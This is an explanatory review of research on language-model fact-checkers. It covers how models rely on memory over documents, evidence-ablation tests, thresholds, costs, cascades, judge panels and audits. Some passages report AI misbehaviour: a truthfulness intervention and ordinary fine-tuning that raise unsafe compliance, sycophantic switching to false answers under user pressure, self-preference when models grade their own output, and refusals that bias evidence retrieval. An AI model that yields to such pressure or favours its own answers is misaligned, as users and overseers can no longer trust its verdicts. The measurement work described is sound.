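Making a model more truthful can make it less safe. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, studied this mainly in Llama 3 8B Instruct, using questions that it answered from memory. They trained a small add-on that made the model give wrong answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They then applied the add-on in reverse to push the model towards correct answers. The last two columns show how often the model responded unsafely to harmful requests from two collections.

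| Strength of the push | Correct on TruthfulQA | Unsafe on AdvBench | Unsafe on StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

A weak intervention barely changed the model's accuracy or how often it refused requests, while a strong one nearly doubled accuracy but made the model comply with most harmful requests. Two existing methods for making models more truthful also increased unsafe responses.

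Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words influence the next one. They measured how much each head contributed to false answers and to refusals, and found that many heads contributed to both. Suppressing the 20 heads with the greatest overlap disrupted the model's refusals. This supports their explanation, though a strong change in any direction might have the same effect. Comparing the result with that of a random change of the same strength would help to rule this out.

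"Truthful" here means correct when answering from memory, which can conflict with being faithful to a document. A model made to rely more on its own knowledge might correct a false document even more often. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this, so their results don't show that an accurate fact-checker must be less safe.

They did find that harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals. After ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model on common-sense questions, unsafe responses rose from 0.8% to 9.2% on AdvBench and from 0.3% to 9.9% on StrongReject. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, they rose to 2.9% and 1.0%. To prevent this, the researchers identified internal features linked to refusals and removed from each training update the part that would change them:

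$$g^{\perp}=g-\Pi(g)$$

Here *g* is the planned update and Π(*g*) is the part of it that affects refusals. With this method, unsafe responses stayed at 0.6% and 0.0%, and accuracy on the common-sense questions was 82.7%, compared with 80.8% for LoRA alone.

Fine-tuning a general model to check claims could weaken its refusals in the same way. This matters little if the model only ever returns "supported" or "unsupported", but if it will also chat with users, developers should retest its refusals after fine-tuning.

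## Remembered knowledge, refusals and user pressure in verdicts

If a model ignores a document that contradicts what it remembers, it gives a wrong verdict, which a test can catch. When the document agrees with its memory, the model can ignore the document and still be right. For example, if a document and a claim both say that the band Queen formed in London, a model trained on thousands of pages about Queen could answer "supported" from memory, and its accuracy score would be the same. The problem appears when the document doesn't mention where the band formed.

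### Verdicts that need no document

Language models can score well at fact-checking from memory alone. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) tested claim checking without documents on nine datasets. GPT-4.1 averaged 84.0 out of 100 on area under the precision-recall curve, while the much smaller Phi-4-mini averaged 76.5 even with retrieved documents.

A model may also give a verdict when it receives no evidence. *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (Yao, Sun and Xue, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 697 claims from news stories that GPT-4o had written from prompts with deliberate errors. The researchers gave it the web search results for each claim, but the search returned nothing for 114 of them. It still gave a verdict on 74 of those 114 claims and got 64 right. The researchers suspect that it took the empty list as a sign that the claim was false,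 which would often be a correct guess because 76% of all the claims were false.

A claim's wording may also help a model judge it. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) had five models judge 61,514 published claims without documents. Of the claims it judged, GPT-4o got 80.5% right when they dated from after its training cut-off and 72.6% right when they were earlier. It probably didn't remember most of the later events, unless OpenAI had updated it with newer data. Saju and colleagues think models may rely on how plausible or formal a claim sounds. A different mix of true and false claims after the cut-off could also explain the result.

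### Taking the evidence away

To find out whether a verdict depends on the document, one can remove the evidence and ask again. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, do this in three steps:

1. The model receives a claim and a document split into numbered sentences. It answers "support", "refute" or "not enough information" and cites the sentences behind its answer.
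2. The researchers delete the cited sentences and ask about the same claim again.
3. They delete whatever the model cites this time and ask again, until they have done this four times.

A model that relies on the document should switch to "not enough information" once the evidence is gone. The researchers measure how much of its original accuracy it keeps:

$$g_r=\frac{a_r}{a_0}$$

Here *a*<sub>0</sub> is the model's accuracy with the full document and *a<sub>r</sub>* is its accuracy after *r* removals, still scored against the original label. The full document supports or refutes every test claim, so *g* should ideally fall to zero. The table gives the results on FEVER, the set of Wikipedia claims by Thorne and colleagues. REAL is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Deng and colleagues trained for this purpose.

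| Model | Accuracy, full document | Kept after one removal | Kept after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 56% | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2% | 45% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83.2% | 33% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 25% | 2% |
| REAL | 95.7% | 1% | 0% |

Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct verdict for 83% of claims when it had the full document, and still gave it for about 47% after the sentences it had cited were removed. For one claim about Queen, the sentence that settled the claim was removed, and the model cited an unrelated sentence for the same verdict.

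Deng and colleagues conclude that these models rely more on memory than on the evidence. The first removal can't establish that, because a document may contain the same fact twice. The four general models also cited only 65% to 70% of the sentences that counted as evidence, so some of their second verdicts could have rested on sentences still in the document. After four removals, Qwen and Gemini had abandoned nearly all their verdicts, which suggests that leftover evidence explained most of the verdicts they kept after the first removal. GPT-4o mini and Llama kept far more, and memory is a likelier explanation for them.

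The results on other datasets fit this reading. On SciFact, whose claims concern research papers, none of the four models kept more than 7% after four removals. Models have probably memorised less about such papers than about Wikipedia topics.

The researchers also compared the models' internal activity as they removed evidence from the prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, this activity moved towards the pattern produced when the model received only the claim. This is weaker support than it seems, because removing evidence already makes the prompt more like one that contains only the claim.

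### Training a model to notice missing evidence

REAL learns from each claim twice. With the full document, the correct output is the verdict and its evidence. With the evidence deleted, it is "not enough information" and no citation. The training minimises

$$-\log P(l^*,E^*\mid c,S)-\log P(\text{not enough},\varnothing\mid c,S\setminus E^*)$$

where *c* is the claim, *S* the document's sentences, *l*\* the correct verdict and *E*\* the evidence. This is close to the *MiniCheck* method of pairing a claim with documents that do and don't support it. FEVER's annotators had not marked every relevant sentence, so the researchers had three language models look for more and added those that most of them chose. Otherwise, some of the "deleted" evidence would have remained in the document.

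The researchers also fine-tuned the same Llama model in the ordinary way, with full documents only. Both versions trained on FEVER alone.

| Dataset | Accuracy: original | Ordinary | REAL | Kept after one removal: original | Ordinary | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 83.1% | 96.2% | 95.7% | 56% | 89% | 1% |
| SciFact | 82.7% | 90.0% | 89.4% | 52% | 90% | 8% |
| Climate-FEVER | 69.4% | 84.5% | 74.9% | 63% | 96% | 4% |
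| Check-COVID | 83.1% | 87.9% | 88.9% | 55% | 91% | 7% |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced an accurate model whose output hardly changed when its evidence was removed, a problem the accuracy score did not show. Remembered knowledge may not be the main reason. The researchers had excluded claims labelled "not enough information", so the model seems never to have seen that answer in training and may have stopped using it.

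REAL's gain is large and carries over to topics outside its training data. Qwen2.5 7B improved similarly, from keeping 40% on FEVER to keeping 1%. On Climate-FEVER, however, REAL was 9.6 points less accurate than the ordinary version. That dataset supplies isolated sentences from several articles instead of a coherent document, and REAL may label such evidence insufficient too often.

The test also doesn't show how REAL handles an ordinary document that is on the right topic but never contained the evidence, because every test document originally contained it. The researchers didn't compare REAL with *MiniCheck*'s models either, which may already have learned the same thing.

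### Missing and mixed evidence in 2026 models

Deng and colleagues tested small or older models. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested four newer ones, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Small 4, with little or no reasoning before the answer. The models could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient. In a test set built from VitaminC, 50 claims had insufficient evidence, and each model answered "supports" or "refutes" for at least 24% of them.

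The models also gave one-sided verdicts when the evidence was mixed. When the prompt only named the four labels, they labelled between 59% and 64% of 150 real-world claims with conflicting evidence as supported or refuted. A prompt that defined "conflicting" in detail and gave three worked examples partly corrected this, lowering the rates to between 21% and 48%.

In a separate conversation, Xu asked the models whether the evidence pointed both ways. Two of them identified the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases where they had chosen a side, so they could evidently detect conflicting evidence even though their verdicts didn't reflect it. Xu did not test whether remembered knowledge influenced which side they chose.

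### Confident mistakes

Correct evidence often fails to change a model's verdict when the model is confidently wrong. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, asked seven models about each claim several times without evidence. They counted a model as confident if it gave the same answer every time. They then supplied correct evidence for the claims it had got wrong.

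Models corrected their confident mistakes in only 25% (GPT-4o mini) to 44% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of cases. DeepSeek-V3 corrected 41% of its confident mistakes and 67% of its uncertain ones. The prompt invited the models to use their own knowledge, so the rates would probably be higher if they had been told to judge only by the document. Even so, models given a correct document can still reach a wrong verdict.

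Results on recent events varied even more. Llama 3 8B corrected at least 95% of its mistakes about events after its training, while Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected less than 30%. However, all the claims about these events were true, so a model that accepted any claim accompanied by a document would have scored 100%.

As a remedy, Sun and colleagues compare how stable a model's answers are with and without the evidence. They run the model *K* times each way, record the probability *p<sub>i</sub>* that it gives to "true" in each run, and calculate

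$$\text{instability}=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}H(p_i)$$

*H* measures uncertainty and is highest when *p* is 50%. The instability is zero if every run gives 90%, and high if some runs give 10% and others 90%. The program uses the answer based on the evidence unless the answer from memory is clearly more stable.

This method had the highest overall accuracy for four of the six models tested, but half of the test evidence was deliberately false. It is suited to finding the truth when sources may be wrong. It would do harm when checking claims against a document, because it discards the document exactly when the model is most confident in its own memory. For that task, a checker could use the comparison only as a warning that memory and document disagree.

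### Refusals that affect the search for evidence

In some systems, the model can refuse before it has any document to check. HerO, an openly available fact-checking system, first has a language model write passages like those a fact-checker might publish about the claim. It then searches for real text that resembles those passages and bases its verdict on what it finds. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, ran HerO with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 claims and changed the instruction for writing the passages.

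| Passages requested | Claims with at least one refusal | Share of passages refused |
|---|---|---|
| HerO's usual kind | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Supporting the claim | 18.8% | 5.3% |
| Opposing the claim | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Balanced | 0.4% | 0.1% |

For 18.8% of claims, the model refused to write at least one of the eight passages requested. It refused an average of 2.3 passages for each of those 94 claims.

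A refusal can bias the evidence because the search depends on what the model wrote. When asked to support the claim that 5G causes COVID-19, the model replied that it couldn't assist, which left the search with nothing about 5G to match. A passage against the claim would lead the search to rebuttals, so a system that asks for both sides could retrieve mainly opposing evidence. This does little harm when the claim is false, but a true claim that sounds dangerous could lose its supporting evidence.

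Bakke and Heggelund did not show that this happened. Searches with supporting passages and searches with opposing passages shared only 42% of the items that either found, compared with 56% for opposing and balanced passages. But the instructions alone would produce much of that difference, and the researchers did not examine the 94 affected claims separately. Final verdicts barely changed. Requests for supporting passages raised the share of "supported" verdicts by four percentage points, whereas refusals would have lowered it.

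The refusal counts also have two weaknesses. The program searched for phrases such as "I am unable to", which a model may use when it doesn't know something. In one counted reply, the model said it was unable to verify a claim about Billie Eilish. Also, 305 of the 500 claims were labelled false, so the model was mostly refusing to support falsehoods. A fairer comparison would include as many requests to argue against true claims.

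To detect refusals, one can search the intermediate text for stock refusal phrases and count them separately for supporting and opposing passages. Nobody seems to have tested a remedy in this system. Bakke and Heggelund suggest gathering evidence from several perspectives, but this would require the same request that triggered the refusals. Refusals were rare under HerO's usual instruction.

Models seldom refuse to give a verdict. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that the GPT-5.4 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined some requests to produce a fact but none to verify one. The four models in Xu's study refused once in 2,140 requests, when Claude Sonnet 5 returned no text for a claim with conflicting evidence.

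### Claim types and languages

Saju and colleagues let their five models answer "no verdict" if they couldn't decide, so these answers are not safety refusals. The accuracy figures below cover only the claims that each model gave a verdict on. The last column shows the share of all claims that the model got right, calculated from its accuracy and no-verdict rate.

| Model | No verdict | Accuracy, factual wording | Accuracy, opinions | Accuracy, both | Right, of all claims |
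|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 64.8% | 78.8% | 73.3% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.6% | 58.2% | 77.1% | 69.4% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.4% | 56.8% | 66.6% | 63.8% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.6% | 45.0% | 57.5% | 54.6% | 41% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 36.7% | 43.2% | 60.9% | 53.4% | 34% |

GPT-4o was the most accurate model when it gave a verdict, but it gave so few that GPT-3.5 Turbo got more claims right overall. The share of claims that got no verdict varied by language but had no consistent link with the type of claim.

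All five models did worse on claims worded as facts than on opinions. For GPT-3.5, the gap remained when the researchers accounted for the claims' language, age and truth label. The categories are less certain, because GPT-3.5 assigned them. The researchers agreed with 48 of the 50 labels they checked, but one of their published examples labels the claim that the coronavirus contains parts of HIV as an opinion.

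GPT-3.5's error rate also varied by language, from 12.5% in Dutch and 17.1% in German to 41.9% in Polish, 46% in Arabic and 49.9% in Serbian. The combination with the highest error rate, 67.6%, was older Serbian claims about the economy or environment that were worded as facts. Fact-checkers in different countries choose different claims, so some of the difference between languages may reflect harder claims rather than weaker language skills.

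The models answered from memory in these tests, and a model might do much better in Serbian if given a Serbian document. The results still indicate where a model's memory is least reliable, and so where a checker that falls back on memory would do the most damage. A sign of this problem is an error rate that differs by language or topic. Saju and colleagues did not test a remedy.

Yao and colleagues found a similar gap between national and local news. Without search results, GPT-4o failed to give a correct, properly reasoned verdict on 39% of claims from national stories and 80% of claims from local ones. Across all claims, adding search results raised the share of correct verdicts from 50% to 71% and cut the share with no verdict from 45% to 16%. But wrong verdicts rose from 4.7% to 13%, most often because the search results were irrelevant. When GPT-4o did give a verdict, its accuracy fell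 from 91% without search results to 84% with them.

### Pressure towards a false answer

A user who writes "I'm sure this is right, please confirm" gives the model a reason to agree that is unrelated to the document. *Factual sycophancy* is the tendency to give up a correct answer under such pressure. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured it in 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, using question answering rather than document checking. They took questions each model had already answered correctly, added a sentence to the prompt, and had the model choose between a true and a false answer.

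| Added to the prompt | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|
| An expert endorses the false answer | 55% |
| An unnamed person endorses it | 46% |
| A reward for choosing it | 33% |
| Most people endorse it | 21% |
| The user believes it, from very unsure to very sure | 17%, 24%, 34%, 47% |
| The user's occupation or a reward, with no answer endorsed | Under 1% |

A model switches when the pressure exceeds its initial preference for the true answer. The researchers measure that preference as

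$$S=\log P(\text{true answer})-\log P(\text{false answer})$$

If *S* is 2 and the added sentence lowers it by 3, *S* becomes −1 and the model gives the false answer. A model that starts at 5 would still give the true answer after the same drop.

The researchers compared 23 base models, trained only to predict text, with instruction-tuned versions of the same size, using the type of pressure that worked best against each model. The tuned version was more robust in 17 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had at most 4 billion parameters, and the sixth was Qwen3-14B, the only model above 7 billion parameters that tuning did not help. Below that size, the effect was mixed. Tuning typically raised the switching rate by 42 percentage points in the models it hurt and lowered it by 9 in those it helped.

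On identical questions, tuning reduced switching from 23.3% to 16.3% across all pairs and types of pressure, mainly by strengthening the initial preference for the truth. Relative to that preference, the tuned models were about as easy to sway as the base models.

How far this carries over to claim checking is uncertain. The answer is in the document, which might help a model resist a mistaken user. But training that gives a model a strong preference for remembered facts could also make it harder for the model to accept a document that contradicts them. De Marez and colleagues did not test this.

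One can test whether a user's opinion sways a checker by asking about the same claim with no opinion stated, with the user in favour and with the user against. The verdict should be the same each time. Judging by the prompts that endorsed no answer, the simplest remedy is to leave the user's opinion out. Choosing an instruction-tuned version is not a dependable remedy for small models.

### Which faults come from safety training

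Only one of the experiments so far retrained the model without the safety data. Zahraei and colleagues did this in their study of misreported documents, and found that the safety data accounted for less than a fifth of the FaithGap on safety topics after preference training.

The available results suggest that something other than safety training causes models to keep their verdicts when the evidence is removed. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia claims, with no safety examples, made this fault much worse in Llama 3.1 8B. Safety training might contribute in other models, but it isn't necessary for the fault. No experiment has linked safety training to the no-verdict answers or the differences between languages either.

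The refusals to write supporting passages seem most likely to come from safety training, since claims about COVID-19 were among those that triggered them. This is an inference, because Bakke and Heggelund had no version of the model without that training to compare.

De Marez and colleagues compared models before and after tuning in their study of user pressure, but the tuning combined instruction following, preference training and whatever safety training each developer used. One model family, OLMo 2, also has published versions from the stages in between. The researchers included these in the overall results but did not analyse them separately, so the contribution of safety training remains unknown.

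## Choosing a checker, setting its threshold and auditing it

Good specialised checkers and good general models usually score about the same on LLM-AggreFact, so the choice between them depends more on what the checker has to read, how many claims there are and what happens to the claims it flags.

### Matching the checker to the work

| Main need | Start with | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Many claims that each restate one passage | A specialised checker or a decision model | How many unsupported claims it passes |
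| Long documents | A checker that can read the whole document | Claims whose evidence lies far apart |
| Tables, arithmetic or several steps | A general model with reasoning | Claims that need the same kind of calculation |
| Documents that may state falsehoods | Any checker that passes a test with paired documents | Each topic separately |
| A reason for every verdict | A general model, HalluGuard or Granite Guardian | Whether the reason identifies the right words |

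Small checkers often read a long document in pieces and can miss evidence that spans two of them. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes a system that partly addresses this. It splits a response into single claims and compares them with source chunks of several sizes, so a large chunk may contain all the evidence that smaller chunks would split up. This is unlikely to help when the evidence lies at opposite ends of the document.

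For sensitive topics, the type of checker is a poor basis for choosing one. General models vary widely in their bias against false documents, and nobody seems to have tested specialised checkers for this bias.

A team that needs explanations should also consider what language its text is in and how much of it needs checking. IBM has trained and tested Granite Guardian only on English, and intends the main models for work with moderate cost and throughput, such as spot checks.

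### What 77% accuracy means for an editor

Suppose an editor has 1,000 claims, of which 50 are unsupported, and a checker that classifies 77% of each kind correctly. On average, it flags 38.5 of the unsupported claims and 218.5 (23%) of the 950 supported ones, so only 15% of its flags are correct.

The general formula is

$$\text{share of flags that are correct}=\frac{uc}{uc+(1-u)f}$$

where *u* is the share of claims that are unsupported, *c* the share of those that the checker catches, and *f* the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags. With 200 unsupported claims instead of 50, the same checker looks much better:

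| Out of 1,000 claims | 50 unsupported | 200 unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims caught | 38.5 | 154 |
| Unsupported claims missed | 11.5 | 46 |
| Supported claims wrongly flagged | 218.5 | 184 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 15% | 46% |
| Share of accepted claims that are unsupported | 1.5% | 6.9% |

The checker may still be worth using in the first case because it leaves the editor with 743 accepted claims, of which 1.5% are unsupported (bottom row), compared with 5% in the original batch.

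*The Future of Facts* sets a stricter standard. If 10% of statements are wrong, a verifier needs an accuracy above 90% to be useful, because accepting everything already achieves 90%. Our editor's first batch would require more than 95%. This standard treats missed errors and false alarms as equally bad, but most editors would rather reread a sound sentence than publish an invented one. In the first batch, the checker catches 38.5 errors and raises 218.5 false alarms, so it is worth using if a missed error does at least 5.7 times as much harm as a false alarm. In the second batch, 1.2 times is enough.

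### Moving the threshold

A checker with a stricter threshold misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms. The following settings all have a balanced accuracy of 77%, and the last three columns show the results of applying them to the batch with 50 unsupported claims.

| Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
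| 95% | 59% | 20.5 | 47.5 | 38% |
| 77% | 77% | 11.5 | 218.5 | 15% |
| 59% | 95% | 2.5 | 389.5 | 11% |

Moving a real checker's threshold would usually change its balanced accuracy too, but the table shows that you can infer little about either kind of error from balanced accuracy alone. A newspaper might want the bottom row, but a team with one part-time reviewer could probably manage only the top row.

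If the score is a reliable probability *p* that the claim is supported, the relative harm of the two errors determines the threshold. Accepting the claim risks a miss, with expected harm (1 − *p*)*M*, and flagging it risks a false alarm, with expected harm *pF*. The checker should therefore accept the claim when

$$p>\frac{M}{M+F}$$

If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

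Many scores aren't reliable enough to use this way without adjustment. Do Rosario and Atef found that when the decision model Jev gave a claim about a 5% probability of being supported, the claim was actually supported 29% of the time. Jev was somewhat overconfident between 92% and 98%, where a cautious editor would set the threshold.

The alternative is to try several thresholds on labelled claims. LLM-AggreFact's maintainers recommend doing this for each kind of data, although they note that frontier models gain little from it. About 400 labelled claims can be too few to settle on a threshold. To decide when Jev should hand a claim to GPT-6 Astra, Do Rosario and Atef chose a threshold 1,000 times, each time using a different four-fifths of their 495 claims. They chose one threshold 669 times and a far stricter one 253 times. Jev would hand over 17% of the claims with the first and 65% with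 the second.

Testing a threshold on the claims used to choose it also makes it look more accurate than it is. In the same experiment, this raised the balanced accuracy of the two models together from 74.1% to 75.8%. Some labelled claims should therefore be set aside for the final test.

### What a verdict costs

In 2024, LLM-AggreFact's maintainers estimated that checking the whole benchmark could cost as much as $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with a small model on one's own hardware. They warned that checking a response sentence by sentence with GPT-4 could easily cost more than ten times as much as writing it.

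In 2026, checking 1,000 claims cost $8.93 with GPT-6 Astra and about $0.05 with Jev, according to Do Rosario and Atef. The average request to GPT-6 Astra had 843 input tokens and 10 output tokens. The other rows below apply the same token counts to list prices from OpenAI and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The last column gives the cost of checking the roughly 13,000 test claims in the original ten datasets, which the 2024 estimate probably covered.

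| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | 1,000 claims | 13,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $8.93 | $116 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $7.14 | $93 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $1.79 | $23 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.09 | $1.16 |
| Jev | – | $0.05 | $0.62 |

A frontier model costs about as much for this job as GPT-4 did, but the cheapest general model now costs about as much as a small checker did in 2024. Low price alone is therefore no longer a reason to choose a specialised checker. Accuracy might still be one, since Luna doesn't seem to have a published score on these claims. These prices will also date quickly, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* already advertises lower costs.

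Reasoning can cost more than reading the document. If GPT-6 Astra wrote 500 tokens of reasoning for each claim, the cost per 1,000 claims would rise from about $9 to $34. Long documents also raise the cost, but Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for text that the model has recently read and stored. Checking 20 claims against a 10,000-token document with Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about $1.60 if the model reread the document for each claim. Storing the document would cut this to about $0.12, plus any storage charge.

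Human review usually costs far more than running the checker. Seo and colleagues needed about four minutes to check an item by hand. At that speed, reviewing the 257 flags in the first batch would take about 17 hours, while the checker's verdicts cost less than $10.

This changes the comparison between strict and lenient models. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, the general frontier model and the best decision model had nearly equal balanced accuracy. At their published rates, if 50 of 1,000 claims were unsupported, the general model would catch about 40 of them and the decision model 34. The general model would also raise 99 more flags, so finding the six extra errors would take 6.6 more hours of reading. That may be worthwhile for a medical publisher but not for a shop checking its product descriptions.

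### Passing doubtful claims to a larger model

A two-stage arrangement, or *cascade*, runs a checker that needs little compute on every claim, and a more compute-intensive one only on claims where the first checker's confidence falls below a threshold. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) tested this with a small entailment model, accepting its verdict only when its confidence was above 99% and passing all other claims to a large language model.

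| | FEVER | SciFact-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Claims settled by the small model | 261 of 659 | 111 of 279 |
| Small model's accuracy on those claims | 98.5% | 90.1% |
| Accuracy, large model alone | 93.3% | 85.9% |
| Accuracy, two stages | 94.0% | 86.2% |

The cascade made about 40% fewer calls to the large model with no measurable loss of accuracy. The threshold had to be strict because the small model was right on only about 68% of the FEVER claims where its confidence was between 90% and 95%.

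In do Rosario and Atef's cascade, Jev answered the claims it was confident about and GPT-6 Astra answered the remaining 30%. This cascade saved more money but let more errors through.

| | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims passed | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| Cascade | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |

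The differences between the three accuracies are within the margin of error. The researchers also sent a similar share of claims to GPT-6 Astra at random, which cost $2.81 and gave 73.4%. This was also too close to the others to tell apart, so Jev's confidence didn't clearly help to choose the right claims. Choosing perfectly would have raised balanced accuracy to 82.9% with only 20% of the claims sent on, so a better signal of doubt would be valuable.

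Confidence did help when Jev worked alone and left doubtful claims unanswered. When it answered only the 56% of claims with the highest confidence, it passed 10.7% of the unsupported claims among them. When it answered only the top 35%, it passed 2.1%. The unanswered claims still need a verdict. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) sensibly proposes sending undecided claims to a further search, a clarification or a stronger check, and never counting them as supported.

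One could instead recheck only the flagged claims. If a second checker were equally accurate and its errors independent, it would confirm about 30 of the 38.5 correct flags in the first batch and 50 of the 218.5 false ones. The share of flags that are correct would rise from 15% to 37%, but missed errors would also rise, from 11.5 to about 20. The second checker can reduce missed errors only by examining accepted claims.

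Real checkers tend to get the same claims wrong, so a second opinion helps less than this calculation suggests. Jev and GPT-6 Astra were both wrong on 66 of the 495 claims, about three times as many as expected if their errors were independent.

### Panels of judges

Shared errors also limit what a panel can add. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge entailment pairs, each of which 100 people had labelled. The number of independent judges that a panel of *k* is worth depends on the average correlation *φ* between the judges' errors:

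$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

On the main dataset, the correlation *φ* was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on about 9% of the pairs. On a second dataset, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the panel.

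Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagreed about, so unanimous verdicts may be more reliable on ordinary claims. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern with ten open models, which together were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Panels that judge facts without a source may also all miss the same error, so *JuryProbe* (2026) checks their riskier "accept" decisions against evidence.

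A panel can do better if it gives more weight to the judges likely to be reliable on each text. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, trained a small program for each of ten models to predict when that model would agree with human experts. The programs used features such as the text's length, complexity and topic. For every response, the system picked the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averaged their scores, weighted by that reliability.

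The researchers measured how closely each method's ranking of answers by groundedness matched the experts', on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement (Kendall's tau):

| Method | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Simple average of all ten judges | 0.58 |
| Best single judge | 0.63 |
| Fixed weights learned from labelled data | 0.65 |
| Judges chosen for each response | 0.68 |

The system improved modestly on the best single judge, while the simple average did worse than that judge. The system also needs labelled training data, and its predictions carried over only partly to new subject areas. Its accuracy fell as responses became longer, so splitting them into claims might help as much as adding judges. A team with enough labels to build such a panel should first use them to find its best single checker.

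### Letting a model check its own output

The evidence favours checking a response with a different model from the one that wrote it, although using the same model is cheap and convenient. The FACTS Grounding judges, for example, slightly favoured their own models' answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models check answers to questions about medical images without telling them which model wrote each answer. The models tended to accept their own answers more readily than other models' answers, and on average this preference was stronger when the answers were wrong. Starting a new conversation is therefore not enough to remove the bias.

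Self-preference doesn't appear in every task. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), four models accepted sound corrections to their own drafts about as readily as a model that hadn't written them, though the study was too small to rule out an effect of less than about 13 percentage points. The corrections concerned explicit instructions and could be verified by a program. Deciding whether a document supports a claim leaves more room for judgement, so the result may not apply to fact-checking.

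A second model also needs to be strong enough to help. In *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025), a small Llama model gained little from checking its own answers, while a larger one was generally worth its extra cost. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) studied models that turn questions into database queries and found that a separate judge predicted errors better than comparing a model's own repeated answers did. The judge's advantage shrank when the model writing the queries was stronger than the judge.

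In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), GPT-4o mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers to maths problems from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion. Better models seem to make subtler mistakes, so a checker that was once adequate may miss more errors after the model it checks improves.

Models can still repair their own text if something else finds the errors. In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini revised its writing in response to a rule-based verifier, and the share of its statements that were correct rose from 64% to 88%. According to the paper, a model can also raise this share by making fewer statements, so a team should check that the revision hasn't dropped useful content.

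### Auditing the checker

A system's own statistics can't show the errors its checker misses. In one of Rajput and colleagues' experiments, the verifier's verdicts implied a steady error rate of about 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. An audit therefore needs labels from people, who should judge each claim without seeing the checker's verdict and agree beforehand on how to treat rounding and partial support.

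The size of the sample determines how precise the result is. For a rate *p* measured on *n* claims, the approximate 95% margin of error is

$$\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin of error for the share of errors caught depends on the number of *unsupported* claims in the sample. With 50 of them, a result of 77% has a margin of 12 points either way, and with 200 the margin is 6 points. If only 5% of claims are unsupported, finding 50 of them means checking about 1,000 random claims, which takes about 67 hours at four minutes each.

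Sampling flagged and accepted claims separately is quicker. Suppose the checker has judged 10,000 claims, flagging 2,570 and accepting 7,430. Reviewers label 200 of the flagged claims and find 30 unsupported, then label 400 of the accepted claims and find 6 unsupported. At those rates, the checker caught about 385 errors and missed about 111, a catch rate of 78%. The labelling took 40 hours and estimates the share of correct flags to within 5 points. But 6 errors in 400 could reflect a true rate anywhere from 0.7% to 3.2%, so the catch rate could be anywhere from about 60% to about 90%. Any extra labelling time should therefore go to accepted claims.

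A random sample will contain few of the cases where checkers are known to fail, so the audit should test those separately:

1. **Multi-step claims.** Reviewers collect claims that require a calculation, a table or evidence from distant passages, including unsupported ones with a single wrong step. They report the results separately, because the easy claims would otherwise hide them.
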